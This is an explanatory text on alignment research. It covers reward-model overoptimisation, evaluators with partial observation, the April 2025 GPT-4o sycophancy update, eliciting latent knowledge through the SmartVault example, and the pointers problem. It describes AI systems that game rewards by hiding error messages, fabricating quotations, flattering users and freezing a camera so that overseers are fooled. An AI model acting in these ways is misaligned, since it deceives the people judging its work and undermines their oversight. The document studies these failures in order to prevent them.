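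Optimisation can also bring out flaws that hardly matter at first. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers, whose true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The starting policy gives the first two answers 49% of the time each and the poor one 2%. The reward model's score is 0.6 times the quality plus 0.4 times a spurious feature. If only the poor answer has that feature, the scores are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. The formula above then gives these results:

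| Penalty weight β | Share of the poor answer | Average score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 0.02 | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

Light optimisation helps because it mostly moves the policy from the second answer to the first. Heavier optimisation moves it to the poor answer, and quality falls while the score keeps rising, which researchers call overoptimisation.

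### Measuring overoptimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this curve in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT in place of human evaluators. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels, optimised policies against the proxies, and scored the results with the gold model.

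They optimised some policies by reinforcement learning. For others they used best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score R followed these formulas:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β·log d)

Here α and β are constants fitted to the data, and this β is not the weight of the KL penalty. The constant α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, while β sets how strongly overoptimisation lowers it. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), and the gain is gone at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain is gone at about 2.7 times that distance. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data with n up to 1,000, and its predictions still held at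 60,000.

Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Larger policies gained less from optimisation but did not overoptimise more. The KL penalty, which developers add to keep a policy from exploiting the reward model's mistakes, worked like stopping training early. It did not raise the gold score at a given distance from the initial policy, though Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their settings.

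In this experiment the gold model is right by definition, so the curves measure how badly a reward model learns the gold model's judgements from a limited sample, but not how often those judgements are wrong. A perfect copy of the gold model would show no overoptimisation, yet it would repeat every error the gold model had learned from InstructGPT's contractors.

Later work has extended and limited the result. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues did not find an explicit law for dataset size. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls the rise and fall remarkably consistent across training methods and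 model sizes.

The fall in gold reward is not inevitable, however. As *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) explains, a reward model that overrates every answer by the same amount still ranks them correctly, so optimising against it does no harm. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026), between 41% and 66% of the final gain in proxy score was not matched by the gold reward, yet the gold reward levelled off rather than collapsing, and sycophancy did not increase.

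### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

More data would reduce the errors that Gao and colleagues measured. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses errors that remain even with unlimited data because evaluators see only part of what the policy did. In the paper's main example, an assistant installs software while the evaluator reads a log. The assistant can run the installation with a setting that discards error messages. If the log then contains nothing about the package, the evaluator cannot tell whether the assistant skipped the installation or tried, failed and hid the failure.

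To illustrate the effect on training, suppose a successful installation is worth 6 points, skipping it 0, a failure with a visible error −5, and a hidden failure −6. Half of all attempts succeed. An evaluator who sees an empty log thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure and an 80% chance that the assistant skipped the installation, so they value the empty log at 0.2 × (−6) + 0.8 × 0 = −1.2 points.

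| Policy | True average | Average as judged from the log |
|---|---|---|
| Install and show errors | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Install and hide errors | 0 | 2.4 |
| Skip the installation | 0 | −1.2 |

Training on the evaluator's judgements therefore produces a policy that hides errors. Showing errors would score higher only if the evaluator put the chance of a hidden failure above five sixths.

Lang and colleagues write G for the true return of a course of events and G_obs for the return that the evaluator expects after seeing the evidence. The evaluator's overestimation error is the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error is the reverse. They then define two failures by comparing a policy with the truly best one:

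- Deceptive inflation means that the policy causes more overestimation on average and looks better to the evaluator. Hiding error messages is an example.
- Overjustification means that the policy causes less underestimation on average but has a lower true return. It pays a real cost to look good.

In one example of overjustification, a package installs silently when all goes well. An evaluator who suspects that silence means nothing was installed will rate the assistant's work too low. Training can then favour a policy that prints a long log the user would rather not have. An evaluator who is too trusting encourages the policy to hide errors instead. Both failures are defined only in terms of the evaluator's errors and the returns, so neither requires an intention to deceive.

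Theorem 4.5 shows that these failures are hard to avoid. If the same events always produce the same evidence, a policy that is optimal for G_obs but not for G must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both when compared with a policy that is optimal for G but not for G_obs.

A natural remedy is to work out how the evaluator interprets the evidence and correct for it, as methods that model the judge's beliefs try to do. Theorem 5.2 shows how far this can go. Let B be a table of the evaluator's beliefs, giving the probability of each course of events after each piece of evidence. Even with unlimited comparisons and exact knowledge of B, the judgements fit any return function of the form

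G + G′ + c

where c is a constant and G′ is any return function that averages to zero under the evaluator's beliefs, whatever the evidence. In the first example, success looks the same in the log whether or not the assistant discarded error messages. If the evaluator thinks it did so in 10% of successes, one could add 90 points to those successes and take 10 from the rest without changing a single judgement, because 0.1 × 90 − 0.9 × 10 = 0. A policy trained on the altered returns would hide errors eagerly. In the silent-package example no such G′ exists apart from zero, so the judgements do determine the true return up to a constant.

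Lang and colleagues tested the theory only in tiny simulated versions of these examples. They also assume a single evaluator whose choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, an assumption they consider optimistic.

### Whether training makes people easier to fool

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for such effects with human evaluators. They trained one 7-billion-parameter model to answer two-choice questions about long passages and another to write programs. For the questions, they used one reward model trained on judgements of similar answers and another trained on general chatbot preferences. They rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests in a larger set, because a pilot study had found that people mostly check code with a few simple tests. Afterwards, 35 evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students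 had ten minutes to judge each program.

| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate, before → after training | Share of wrong outputs they approved |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points while correctness barely changed. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators became less accurate than chance. The trained model invented quotations and statistics to support wrong answers. Its wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, correctness improved and wrong outputs fooled people much less often.

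*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a 2026 critique by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, found serious problems in the original study's code. The reward models never received the passage that a question was about. The policy received only the first part, which for 86% to 88% of questions did not contain enough to determine the answer. The policy could therefore hardly learn to answer correctly, and the reward models could reward little except plausibility. Chandna and colleagues supplied the full passages, switched to a newer model and reran the version with the general reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original study it had stayed near 50%.

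Wen's team told the critics that they had limited the information deliberately, since real evaluators often cannot read everything. But they did not mention this in their paper, which presented the set-up as ordinary practice. The question-answering results are therefore weak evidence about ordinary feedback training, but they illustrate what happens when a reward model lacks the evidence it needs. The programming results are stronger evidence because Wen's team openly made the weak reward part of the design, although length limits cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, and they accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

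### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

That incentive showed in ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people used. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. OpenAI said the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

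The new version did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy among its release checks and released the model because of the positive results. It later called this the wrong decision. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. The restoration took about 24 hours.

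The trial with users could not have exposed the problem reliably because, like the new reward signal, it measured whether people liked the answers. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* adds that the update gave too much weight to short-term feedback. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no experiment that isolates the effect of the thumbs-up signal, so the exact cause remains uncertain.

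### Automatic graders and tests

Developers increasingly replace human judgements with automatic checks, such as running a program's tests or comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) argues that a fixed check has no learned reward model to exploit, so the only way to fail is to find an output that passes without being correct. But an incorrect output that passes reveals the same gap between judgement and intended concept, with the check as the evaluator. The two easy tests that Wen and colleagues used as a reward were such a check.

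A proof that passes a proof checker is almost always valid, but other checks have bugs. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) studied realistic bugs in checkers for mathematics, code and software tool calls. Simple search and learning methods found outputs that a faulty checker wrongly accepted, and so earned high rewards for mostly incorrect work.

The direction of the error also matters. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) compared an exact checker with seven deliberately degraded versions. Damage grew 2.3 times as steeply with error when the checker was too generous as when it was too strict. One likely reason is that a strict checker withholds reward from some good answers, while a generous one rewards bad answers and so trains the policy to produce them. The experiments used one training method and models with 4 billion parameters.

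Even a check that works perfectly may cover only some answers. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) studies a reward that a model gets for claiming that a statement is provable or that code is correct, whether or not the claim is true and without having to prove it. The model can then earn reward by bluffing, so the honest alternative has to succeed often enough to compete.

Many tasks have no exact check, so developers ask a language model to grade answers against a written list of criteria, called a rubric. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained a model on medical questions this way and tracked it with a separate, stricter benchmark. Both scores rose at first, but the benchmark score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the rubric score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the benchmark score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps. Gao and colleagues found the same pattern with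 a learned reward model instead of a rubric. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* found that language-model graders also favour vague and sycophantic answers more than people do.

*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, cites work describing a "reliability cliff", where agreement with the truth drops sharply once a reward can no longer be checked mechanically. Automatic checks therefore nearly remove the problem when they capture the whole intended concept. Otherwise, they move it to a new evaluator that makes its own mistakes.

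### Mistakes and disagreements

Evaluators can also disagree without anyone being wrong. If one person prefers short answers and another prefers detailed ones, more evidence about the answers may not lead them to agree. But if they disagree about whether a program works, at least one of them is mistaken, and a better test can show which. The students in Wen's programming study were judging a matter of fact, and the correlation between their judgements was only 0.63, so their disagreements were due to errors.

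A standard reward model treats both cases alike. Suppose 60% of evaluators firmly prefer short answers and 40% firmly prefer detailed ones. The reward model learns a score gap of about 0.4, the same gap it would learn if every evaluator slightly preferred short answers and chose them 60% of the time. If β is 0.1 and the initial policy gives both kinds of answer equally often, the trained policy gives short answers about 98% of the time, so the minority almost never gets what it wants. Asking users what they want, or letting them choose, might help, but better evidence would not. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI conceded that one default personality cannot suit 500 million weekly users and promised them more control.

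Sycophancy often mixes matching a person's tastes with matching their mistaken beliefs. If someone asks for a poem, one in a style they love is a better answer, but someone who believes a medical myth should hear that it is false. The feature "matches the user's beliefs, biases and preferences", which Sharma and colleagues found highly predictive of human preferences, covers both cases, so its weight overstates how much the data reward error.

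### How much feedback gets right

There is a good case that current feedback mostly conveys what people mean. In the data that Sharma and colleagues analysed, truthful answers were more likely to be preferred. They also sampled answers from a model instructed to be sycophantic and kept the ones that the Claude 2 reward model scored highest. This reduced sycophancy, but using a reward model that always favoured the truth reduced it much further. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the answers selected with the Claude 2 reward model were still sycophantic, compared with about 25% of those selected with the truth-favouring one.

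The critique of Wen and colleagues supports the same view. The reward model that helped to raise accuracy from 49% to 72% had learned from ordinary users' preferences between chatbot answers, not from correct solutions to those questions. Once it was given the passage, favouring answers that people tend to like also favoured correct ones. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) cites a finding that a reward model's accuracy on human preferences predicts the trained policy's quality better than the other tests compared. Even after thumbs-down ratings had contributed to its failed update, OpenAI described them as often useful because they usually mean that something went wrong.

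This evidence is strongest for average quality on questions where people can recognise a good answer with modest effort. It is weaker for cases where the evaluator misses the relevant fact, because these may be too rare to change an average and human ratings will not reveal them. Wen and colleagues could count the wrong programs that their students had approved, but only because someone had already written a fuller set of tests.

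## Getting a model to report what it knows

Evaluators who miss a fact can sometimes learn it from the AI system they are judging, because the system had to work it out to do its job. Christiano and colleagues set out the problem of eliciting this latent knowledge in a December 2021 report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC). In announcing the report, ARC described the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI system's model of the world and a human's.

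### The SmartVault

The report's main example is the SmartVault, an imaginary building that protects a diamond. It is full of sensors and of actuators, meaning devices that act on the room. The owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot operate the actuators well enough to stop a skilled robber, so an AI system operates them instead.

The core of the system is a predictor that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show if the vault carries them out. People rate the forecast videos rather than the action sequences, most of which are too complicated for them to follow, and another model learns to predict their ratings. The system then searches through many action sequences and picks the one whose forecast has the best predicted rating.

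Some sequences keep the diamond safe, while others swap it for a fake or interfere with the camera. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a plain-language account of the report, describes a thief who tapes a photo of the diamond over the lens. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the camera has a 3% chance of showing an empty pedestal under the best plan for guarding the diamond, and no chance under a plan that freezes the camera's picture. If the rating is the probability that the video shows the diamond, guarding scores 0.97 and freezing scores 1. The search picks the plan that freezes the picture, even if only one plan in a million works that way and nobody meant the system to deceive.

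The owner could add cameras that watch one another, or send someone to look. Christiano and colleagues think such precautions are sensible but do not want to rely on them, because a sufficiently clever plan might defeat them all. In the worst case, the system might incapacitate the person sent to look and write their report itself. They also doubt that adding more and more sensors would do much to protect the diamond from the system guarding it. Developers could refuse to build systems that choose plans nobody understands, but if such systems work very well, someone will have a strong incentive to build them.

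### What the predictor has to represent

The predictor learns by comparing its forecasts with real footage, without using human opinion. Suppose a plan freezes the picture and a guard then walks through the room. The footage will not show the guard, but a predictor that treats the camera as working will forecast one. To get such cases right, the predictor needs some internal state that differs between frozen and working cameras and affects the forecast. In this limited sense, the predictor "knows" about the tampering.

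Christiano and colleagues do not formally define knowledge and do not expect to have a definition until someone solves the problem. Their informal signs that a model knows a fact are that the fact has observable effects, and that some feature of the model's computation reliably correlates with the fact and improves the model's performance because of that correlation.

The argument is weaker for facts that leave little trace in the footage. If a perfect fake replaces the diamond, a predictor might forecast the picture from a rule such as "the pedestal looks the same after these actions", without tracking where the real diamond went. The authors think a predictor that forecasts the results of such a swap very likely represents the loss of the diamond. That is a judgement about what models tend to learn, because the need to forecast the picture does not guarantee that a model represents the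 loss.

### The reporter

Christiano and colleagues picture the predictor as first inferring what is happening and then generating video from that inference, although real networks may not divide so neatly. The reporter is an added part that answers questions using the result of the first stage, so it can draw on anything the predictor has inferred, including things the video will never show.

To train the reporter, developers need questions that people can answer reliably. They could get these by having a weak AI system operate the vault, because people could then understand everything that happens from the video and the list of actions. The weak system may sometimes tamper with the camera, but only in obvious ways. People answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?", and training adjusts the reporter until its answers match theirs. This would not work for a strong system's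 plans, because people would often answer wrongly.

The reporter is meant to catch plans that fool the camera. Before the vault carries out a plan, an evaluator watches the predicted video and asks the reporter whether the diamond will still be on the pedestal. If the reporter answers no, the evaluator can reject the plan, even if the video looks good and the evaluator doesn't understand how the trick works. The search can be as powerful as before, but fooling the camera no longer helps a plan get accepted.

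A solution also has to keep the system competitive with an "unaligned benchmark", which *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* defines as the same system trained with no attempt to get honest answers. The system with a reporter must run in about the same time, do its original task about as well, and take only slightly more computation to train. If getting honest answers were much more expensive, developers would have an economic reason to do without them.

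Researchers hope that a reporter trained on easy questions will also answer hard ones honestly, by translating what the predictor has already computed. But its answers to easy questions cannot show whether it is translating.

### The direct translator and the human simulator

To see what could go wrong, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor makes its forecasts with a Bayes net. The net has nodes for the actions and for the first and second parts of the video, plus hidden nodes that might stand for anything from the voltage on a wire to the presence of a robber. The predictor takes the actions and the first part of the video as given, computes the probabilities of everything else, and outputs its forecast of the second part. The data labellers have a different net. They see the actions and both parts of the video, infer the rest, and answer each question using the nodes it is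 about.

The direct translator computes the value of each human node from the predictor's nodes. The human net might have one node for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault", "in a robber's bag" and "out of the country". The predictor might have a node for every point in space, recording what is there. The translator finds the diamond among these points and sets the human node to match.

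The human simulator takes only the actions, the first part of the video and the forecast of the second part. It uses the human net to infer what a person would believe after seeing them. The direct translator gives what the person should believe given everything the predictor has inferred.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a plan freezes the picture and lets a robber take the diamond. The predictor has followed the actions through to their effects and gives a 97% probability that the diamond is outside the vault, so the direct translator reports a 3% chance that it is still inside. A person cannot follow the actions. They start with a 10% chance of theft and think that the camera would miss one theft in twenty. After seeing the diamond in the video, they put the chance of theft at

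0.10 × 0.05 / (0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 1) ≈ 0.006

The human simulator therefore reports a 99.4% chance that the diamond is still inside. The person has reasoned correctly from what they know, but the predictor has information they lack.

The table compares the two reporters' answers to the question "Is the diamond still in the vault?"

| What happens | Forecast video | Direct translator | Human simulator |
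|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A robber takes it in plain view | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| A robber tapes a crooked photo over the lens and takes it | Obvious photo | No | No |
| The vault freezes the picture and a robber takes it | Diamond | No | Yes |
| A robber takes it with a trick that the predictor also misses | Diamond | Yes | Yes |

People can correctly label the safe diamond, the visible theft and the crooked photo, but the two reporters give the same answers in all of these cases. They give different answers about the frozen picture, which people would label wrongly. When a trick also fools the predictor, the direct translator is honest but not truthful, because it can report only what the predictor has inferred.

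For most of the report, the authors assume that the labels contain no errors. They see several promising ways to make errors rare or harmless, such as penalising an answer only when a person judges it clearly worse than some alternative. This method also makes a person's exact wording matter less. They consider the tie that remains even with perfect labels a more fundamental obstacle.

An appendix states the problem exactly using the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die at each step according to fixed rules. The predictor assigns probabilities to complete histories of the cells. Humans see only the counts of live cells in large blocks of the grid, and they explain changes in these counts by objects, such as one made of five cells that moves diagonally. When someone asks whether that object is at a certain place, the translator adds up the probabilities of all the histories in which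 the cells there form the right pattern. The simulator works out the block counts and reports what a person would infer from them. The correct translation is clear in this case, so a method that produces the simulator has failed.

Real models reason in messier ways than either example, but Christiano and colleagues argue that a good training method should still work when a predictor uses a Bayes net. They expect messiness to make honest reporting harder, if anything, and they found similar failures in the other simple cases they tried.

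### Other bad reporters

The human simulator is only one of many reporters that could do well in training and badly afterwards. It need not aim to please people. Another reporter might learn to work out where the diamond is from the video alone, using concepts unlike any person's and ignoring the predictor's hidden nodes. It would get the easy questions right but miss the frozen picture. A third might reason like an expert who checks for every software flaw known to humans, and miss only tricks beyond human knowledge.

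Other candidates are silly, such as a reporter that answers correctly except in 2022, when it always says "banana". Christiano and colleagues ignore these because they expect ordinary methods of discouraging needless complexity to remove them. A reporter that works out its answers from the video alone is harder to rule out, because it may be simpler than a translator if the predictor's concepts are very different from ours. Preventing the reporter from modelling people would therefore not be enough, because its answers must depend on what the predictor has inferred about the diamond.

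### The builder and the breaker

Christiano and colleagues test ideas with a game between a builder, who proposes a training method, and a breaker, who looks for a case where it would fail. In the first round, the builder proposes training on easy questions, and the breaker supposes that the predictor and the humans use different Bayes nets. The builder describes the reporter that training should find in that case, the direct translator, and the breaker points out that training might find the human simulator instead.

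The builder can then argue that the breaker's case makes no sense, or that training would find the translator after all. If the argument succeeds, the breaker must find another case. Otherwise, the builder must propose another method. In the report's later rounds, the builder tries richer ways of labelling the data, as well as regularisers, which are penalties meant to steer training towards the translator.

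To win, the breaker has to argue that the model understands the question, that its answer is plainly wrong, and that it has the information to answer correctly. Suppose a predictor forecasts that a convincing fake will replace the diamond, and can also predict how people use the word "diamond". If its reporter answers that the diamond is still there, the breaker wins. Either player can ask for more detail, much as a mathematician can ask for the missing steps in an informal proof. The researchers hope to find either a method that seems to work on paper or a case that defeats every method they can think of and makes them doubt that the problem has a solution.

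*Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* explains that in worst-case reasoning the breaker can use any counterexample, however improbable. Christiano and colleagues chose this standard because they fear that a method that works for human-level AI could fail soon afterwards, with little warning and no time to develop another. They also think the standard speeds up research, because they can test many methods on paper in the time it would take to run one experiment.

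### Narrow elicitation

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* also makes the task easier by requiring good answers only to questions that people already understand, and only where the right answer would be clear to someone who knew what had happened. The report calls this narrow elicitation. For example, swapping the diamond for a fake and running away with it is clearly robbery. Replacing its atoms one by one with other carbon atoms over many years is a borderline case, which the report sets aside.

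The reporter also does not have to explain events that humans cannot understand. In one of the report's examples, tiny machines in Bob's brain influence what he says. When Alice asks him for a random number, he says seven. The reporter may attribute this to chance, because people would have had no better explanation. When she asks him for the capital of France, he says Paris, and people assume that he remembers learning it. If a machine has replaced that part of his brain and produces the answer, a reporter that gives the same explanation is clearly wrong. The reporter has to distinguish a scene that looks normal for ordinary reasons from one that looks normal because someone has arranged it.

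Christiano and colleagues think narrow answers may be enough to use powerful AI safely. If people can find out whether they are really safe and well, they can leave harder questions about what they want to their future selves. The authors acknowledge that this plan could miss some manipulation. For example, an advertisement designed to change someone's values over five years might not make any narrow answer false. They propose a separate defence against such manipulation, but describe it only as their best guess.

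### Is the worst case the right standard?

The obvious objection to a worst-case standard is that it rejects methods that would work in practice. Training on easy questions might produce a direct translator in every network anyone ever builds, but the game still rejects this method if someone can imagine one network where it fails. Researchers might then spend years on contrived schemes to avoid a failure that experiments could have shown to be rare. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* warns that many of the report's counterexamples will seem far-fetched or fussy, and says the report's authors admit this. *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* points out that researchers can also play the game with probabilities, with the builder arguing only that a method will probably work.

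Christiano and colleagues want a solution that does not depend on hoping that simple methods will work, especially if AI advances quickly, though they do not claim that such methods will fail. Some optimists they had talked to expected that it would be easy to get honest answers even from very capable systems. Others expected to manage with weaker systems, whose tasks people can break into parts they understand, until those systems help to find a better solution. Christiano and colleagues argue that theory is useful in both cases because it shows which failures to test for and how far to trust other methods.

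*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* also describes a fallback for dealing with a powerful system at short notice, using methods that the game rejected. It involves training many reporters with different data and regularisers, and treating a plan as dangerous if any of them reports tampering. When reporters that all did well in training disagree about a new case, those that give the answer a person would give are more likely to be the bad ones, so a warning from even one reporter deserves attention. This reasoning fails if training rewards a reporter for raising alarms. According to the paper, such a mixture of methods could plausibly work in fairly simple cases, but would almost certainly break down for large models that search internally for ways to achieve a goal.

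The objection is right that a counterexample proves only that a method has no guarantee, not how often it would fail. People have less reason to insist on a guarantee if they expect early failures to be visible and progress to be slow enough to leave time to respond. A guarantee may also be unattainable. In the 2021 report, Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution is possible at about 50%.

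### How the problem compares with reward modelling

The SmartVault already contains a reward model, which predicts how people will rate the forecast videos. It has the same weakness as the reward model OpenAI used to train its robot hand, because people judge only the picture. The reporter is meant to tell them what the picture doesn't show. If training produces a human simulator instead, the reporter only repeats what they would have believed anyway, and the search again favours plans that fool them.

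| | Reward modelling | Eliciting latent knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| What people judge | A piece of behaviour or an answer to a prompt | What is true of a scene |
| What they see | The clip or the text | The video and the list of actions |
| What the model learns to produce | A score | An answer to a question |
| Where an error does harm | Training moves the policy towards outputs that the reward model overrates | The search picks plans whose tampering the reporter fails to report |

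In both cases, selection makes rare errors matter. A reporter could be right about nearly every plan and still fail on the one the search chooses, just as a reward model can be accurate on ordinary answers and wrong about the ones a policy learns to give. But reward models learn people's tastes as well as their beliefs about facts, while narrow elicitation concerns only facts.

A reporter also differs from an ordinary reward model in the information it can use. The predictor learned from footage, so its internal state has to reflect much of what affects the footage, whether or not people notice it. The reporter has access to that state, but an ordinary reward model may receive only the output that people judged. In Lang and colleagues' example of an assistant installing software, a reward model that receives only the log cannot distinguish a skipped installation from a hidden failure, however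 developers train it. A reporter might be able to, if it could read the internal state of a model that represents what happened.

Some reward models do have relevant knowledge. One built from a language model may represent that a claim is false even as it predicts that people will approve of it. Christiano and colleagues add that the problem of eliciting knowledge arises for any trained model that has learned something useful for its task, including a policy with no separate predictor. Developers could therefore try attaching a reporter to the policy. But there is less reason to expect a policy to represent the missing fact, because a predictor has to forecast the effects of tampering correctly, while a policy needs only habits that earn reward. The software assistant, for example, could learn to discard error messages every time without representing whether an installation had failed.

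## Which concept the human meant

A direct translator can work only if something in the predictor's model corresponds to each human term. In the Game of Life example, every object people talk about is a pattern of cells, so each term has a counterpart in the model. But a model could predict the world better than people do and still contain nothing that matches one of their concepts.

### The pointers problem

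John Wentworth describes this difficulty in *The Pointers Problem*, to which Demski later responded in an essay of the same name. He imagines an AI system that shows someone pictures from different possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. In one world, a genocide is taking place in a country that gets little attention. The pictures don't show it, so the person ranks that world as highly as a similar one without the genocide. If the pictures from another world show mass graves and the person ranks that world low, the system may learn only that people dislike genocides that appear in the news.

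The person wanted the genocide not to happen, whether or not they saw it. This seems to mean that the system should aim at the actual state of the world, not at people's estimate of it. But Wentworth asks what this would mean for someone who wants ghosts to be happy. That person doesn't just want to believe that the ghosts are happy, but if there are no ghosts, no state of the world counts as the ghosts being happy.

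He concludes that human values are a function of latent variables in people's own models of the world. People care about trees, friends and other people's happiness, all of which they infer from what they see and hear. They can also care about strangers they will never meet or think about, because a person's model can produce a description of a stranger when needed without storing one for everyone in advance. The pointers problem is to say what in the world, or in another model of it, corresponds to these latent variables, and what "corresponds" means.

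Some concepts clearly point to something in the world. Trees all over the Earth share a pattern, and examining one tree gives information about others, so even an alien with a very different model of the world could notice the pattern. The concepts of a ghost and a perpetual motion machine probably point to nothing.

Developers might try to avoid the question by describing the system's possible actions and asking people to rank those instead of pictures. Wentworth replies that people cannot foresee all the effects of an action, and that some actions don't fit into their models at all, just as genetic engineering might not have fitted into a premodern thinker's. The system must either predict with the human model and inherit its mistakes, or predict with a better model in which the things people value may not be defined.

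### One cause or a cluster of symptoms

In *The Pointers Problem*, Demski illustrates the dilemma with depression. Many psychologists believe depression is a set of conditions that strongly reinforce one another, although people talk about it as if it were a single hidden cause. Suppose the conditions are low mood, poor sleep, fatigue, loss of appetite and withdrawal from friends. A diagram that connects every pair of these five conditions has ten links. A diagram that instead connects each condition to a hidden variable called "depression" needs only five.

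The hidden variable is useful if it makes the model shorter or faster to run without making it fit the data worse. It is also a claim about the world, since a hidden cause could in principle vary while its symptoms stay the same. The two diagrams might fit the same medical records but predict different effects of treatment. If a drug directly improves only sleep, the hidden-cause diagram predicts no change in the other four symptoms, because the arrows run from depression to sleep and not back. In the cluster diagram, better sleep can reduce fatigue, which can make it easier to see friends.

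Suppose an AI system uses the cluster diagram, while its owners can think of depression only as a hidden cause. They ask the system to cure a patient, and all five symptoms disappear. They then ask whether the depression is gone or is still there without symptoms. These are different states in the owners' model but the same state in the system's model, so nothing in the system's model favours either answer.

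Demski says that the system should not aim to convince people that it has cured depression, and that it should not go back to the flawed human model, because it would then treat patients worse. Wentworth suggests translating between the two models as faithfully as possible, as one would between languages. Demski objects that there may be no good translation. In that case, he would like the system to fail gracefully instead of acting on the best of several bad translations.

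Demski prefers to start from what people believe about the AI system. Someone might trust a psychiatrist who won a Nobel Prize for a new theory of depression to judge their depression more accurately than they could, even if they didn't understand the theory. People could come to trust an AI system's estimates in the same way. The system would then use whichever models people believe track the things they care about. Demski stresses that the system's estimates should correlate with the true value, as people conceive of it, and not with people's own estimates, because rewarding the system for matching those would reward it for fooling people.

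This gives the intended concept a meaning even where people are not the best judges of it. That meaning still depends on people being right about which systems to trust, and a system could mislead them about that too.

People may also not know how their values should change when their model of the world does. Demski extends the ghost example to someone who sees honesty, diligence and loyalty to family as ways of pleasing their ancestors' ghosts. If this person learned that there are no ghosts, they might keep the values and drop the explanation, give up everything they had justified by the ghosts, or try to work out what they would have valued anyway. Even if a system could predict their reaction, they might not trust it themselves and might want help thinking it through.

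Demski lists five related problems that people tend to run together:

- **Amplified values.** People cannot fully evaluate their options, so someone has to say what a better evaluation would be.
- **Compressed pointers.** Nobody can write out human values in full, so a small amount of information has to direct a system towards them.
- **Identifiability.** Many different sets of values fit the same human behaviour.
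- **Ontology mismatch.** A system's model may lack the concepts in which people's values are expressed.
- **Wireheading and manipulation.** A system that tries to satisfy people's values may gain by changing those values into ones that are easier to satisfy.

### Finding the correspondence

Christiano and colleagues call the part of eliciting latent knowledge that deals with mismatched concepts "ontology identification". In this special case, the predictor reasons with a probabilistic model that corresponds in some way to the human one, and the difficulty is finding the correspondence. For example, people might think in terms of solid objects while the predictor thinks in terms of atoms. They find this picture useful but unlikely. They also imagine a predictor that makes long-term forecasts using unfamiliar principles of sociology, without reference to any individual's beliefs or preferences.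 They worry most about messy mismatches, in which the predictor's concepts are neither higher-level nor lower-level versions of ours.

Christiano has also written the problem as a pair of formulas. The human model consists of a set of possible histories of the world, a probability P for each history s, and a function O that gives the observations, such as a video, that each history would produce. An ideal human sees the observations ω, uses Bayesian inference to work out which histories are likely, and answers the question q accordingly:

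HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω))

The AI system has its own histories s′, with probabilities P′ and observations O′. The intended answer also needs a map c, which turns each of the system's histories into the human history that describes the same events:

IntendedAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | O′(s′) = ω)))

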